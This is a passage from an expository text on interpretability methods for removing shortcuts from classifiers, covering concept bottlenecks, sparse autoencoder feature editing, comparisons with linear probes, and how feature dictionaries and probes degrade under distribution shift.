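*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) found that the effect of deleting concepts depended heavily on whether the model was retrained afterward. It used waterbird and landbird images like those described earlier, with the background as the shortcut. Retraining a linear bottleneck with only the bird concepts raised accuracy in the worst groups by 13.3 and 13.1 percentage points. A second, more flexible bottleneck gained 10.1 and 6.4 points. Setting the weights on background concepts to zero without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 points, but lowered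 accuracy on waterbirds by 23.2 points over land and 53.2 points over water.

The paper takes the collapse as a sign that the linear bottleneck had exploited the backgrounds so fully that no useful signal remained without them. A simpler explanation is also possible. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird if this score is above zero:

$$2\times\text{water background}+0.5\times\text{webbed feet}-1.2$$

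Deleting the background term leaves every waterbird with a score of −0.7 and every landbird with −1.2, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird. Webbed feet still separate the two groups perfectly, and changing the constant from −1.2 to −0.25 would make every classification correct. The success of retraining on bird concepts alone fits this explanation, since it shows that those concepts contained useful information. Anyone who deletes a concept should therefore expect to refit at least the constant.

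### Deleting features inside a text classifier

If a network's own features are readable, nobody has to name concepts in advance. But one feature may combine a shortcut with a useful signal. *FIND* (2020) asked people recruited online to judge features inside text classifiers by the phrases that activated them, then disabled the features that people did not associate with the intended class. This reduced gender bias with little loss of accuracy in classifiers that predicted occupations from biographies, but gender bias rose in two classifiers of abusive language. Many of their features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so people had kept them. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, on average 18 out of 30, bias fell on both datasets by most measures, but the classifiers lost features that had also detected abuse.

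Sparse autoencoders try to pull such mixtures apart. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h=\sum_i z_i v_i+b+\epsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature in a given text. Most strengths are zero. The constant $b$ is the same for every text, and $\epsilon$ is the part that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Training penalizes the sum of the strengths, much as the lasso penalizes weights. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

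In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used such dictionaries to edit a profession classifier built on a small language model. Its training biographies were only of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output, and a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. The test set contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

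| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct profession, worst group | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Features removed by a person | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Individual neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

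This is the strongest evidence for readable parts inside a network. Editing and retraining used only the biased biographies, yet made the classifier as accurate as one trained on balanced data. Refitting the last layer on balanced cases, as described earlier, would have required biographies of female professors and male nurses. The person's choices also protected the worst-performing group better than an automatic choice that used balanced data.

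Retraining could have made the model rely on gender again, because any remaining trace of gender would still have predicted profession perfectly in the training data. In the earlier example, refitting after deleting one proxy gave a large weight to its stand-in. Here, the match with gender fell further after retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the person had evidently removed most of the usable traces.

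Marks and colleagues say the method works even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Their test gives limited support for this, because gender is an obvious thing to look for in a biography and a feature for female pronouns is easy to judge. A feature for antibiotic orders would be as hard to judge inside a network as in a short score.

Others have repeated the test with variations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained dictionaries specialized in a particular kind of text, chose the features with balanced data instead of human judgement, and raised the accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a new way of finding the relevant features in three language models. Its accuracy on professions was similar to the original method's or slightly better, and the match with gender stayed near 50%. The approach works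 beyond one small model, but these replications use the same biographies and shortcut as the original test.

### Sparse features compared with ordinary probes

Another use of these features is to build a new classifier, in the hope that a few meaningful features will hold up better than thousands of raw activations. The natural alternative is a linear probe, usually a logistic regression fitted directly to the activations. It takes little compute and needs no dictionary of features, but its weights don't correspond to named concepts.

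Sparse features gave weaker results under covariate shift, as mentioned earlier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested them under three conditions in which a simpler description of the data ought to help. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the training labels. On average across tasks, adding classifiers built on sparse features to a set of standard methods did not improve the results under any of these conditions.

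One of the classifiers in these tests used 128 of about 16,000 features. A person could read a list of 128 labels but would struggle to follow how the features combine, so even if this classifier had won, it would have been only a modest win for readability.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers also published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and said they would give the approach lower priority. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* as evidence that classifiers using sparse features do worse than classifiers using the full activations when the data change.

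These findings are compatible with the successful edits of the profession classifier. A dictionary leaves out part of the activations (between 1% and 15% of their variance in the work by Marks and colleagues), and a classifier built only on the dictionary loses any useful information in that part. When someone edits an existing classifier, the unexplained part can stay in place, and the dictionary only has to isolate the shortcut well enough to remove it. The comparison with probes also tests accuracy without human help, whereas the edit depends on a person who knows that a nurse's gender is irrelevant. The later replications support using sparse features for editing, but they do not overturn the negative results on using them as a classifier's inputs.

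### When the explanation fails and the network does not

People usually train a dictionary once, on ordinary text, and then use it on whatever text the language model receives. A shift in the text can therefore affect the dictionary separately from the model. For example, suppose a network's activations vary along a single direction in training, and the dictionary contains only that direction. If the activations on new text vary along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the old one, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of their squared size, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees. The network's predictions may still be as good as before, because the network does not use the dictionary.

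Lim and colleagues generalize this to many directions. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the main directions of the activations on the new text, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the main directions in the dictionary. They define the gap between them as

$$\Delta=\lVert\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\rVert_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example with one direction, $\Delta^2/2$ equals $\sin^2\theta$. They proved that the avoidable loss from projecting onto the dictionary's directions always lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$. In a small artificial network, they rotated and rescaled the inputs step by step, and both the gap and the dictionary's error grew with the shift.

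They then tested dictionaries on language models with three kinds of unfamiliar text: newer web pages, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false statements. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's version and measured the change in the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word. With a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the loss changed by 0.0406 on the false-statement prompts, or about a 4% change in the probability the model typically gave to the correct word. Their correction, which adjusts the dictionary's directions using about 2,000 unlabelled activations, reduced this to 0.0017. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the change only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

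An error in the directions can mislead someone reading the features more than a 4% change suggests. On a prompt that led GPT-2 to predict the word "American", the three most important features in the original dictionary together seemed to push the model away from words for nationalities (a score of −0.55). In the corrected dictionary, the same features at the same strengths pushed it towards those words (+1.39). A reader who relied on the original dictionary would have misunderstood the prediction, even though the network was working as usual.

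The gap cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Lim and colleagues closed it completely by only rotating the dictionary, a measure of how well the top features accounted for the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The full correction closed only part of the gap but raised the measure to 0.96. The full correction also changes what each feature's direction does in the model, so a label given to a feature on ordinary text may no longer fit. It can make a dictionary more accurate on new text, but it doesn't show which of the old labels still apply.

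The score for a readable part can fall because the new data contain less information, even if the part still works. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task in which the best possible prediction is known exactly. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg used probes to predict the studies' total weight from the network's internal values. After a shift, the probes' $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest score possible from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probes' drop does not by itself show that the representation was damaged.

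Garg therefore measures a probe against two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, here 0.01 before the shift and 0.09 after it, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict:

$$\frac{0.64-0.01}{0.82-0.01}\approx0.78,\qquad\frac{0.40-0.09}{0.47-0.09}\approx0.82$$

The network's internal values thus kept about the same share of the available information, but its predictions got worse by more than the loss of information can explain. Before the shift, their error was within 3% of the error of a benchmark that is given how much the studies' true effects differ. Afterwards, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the benchmark's error. Some of the gap may come from the benchmark's extra information, which matters more when the data are less informative, but a network can also keep information internally and fail to use it well. Someone who monitored only the probe, even after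 correcting for the floor and ceiling, would have missed the decline in the predictions.
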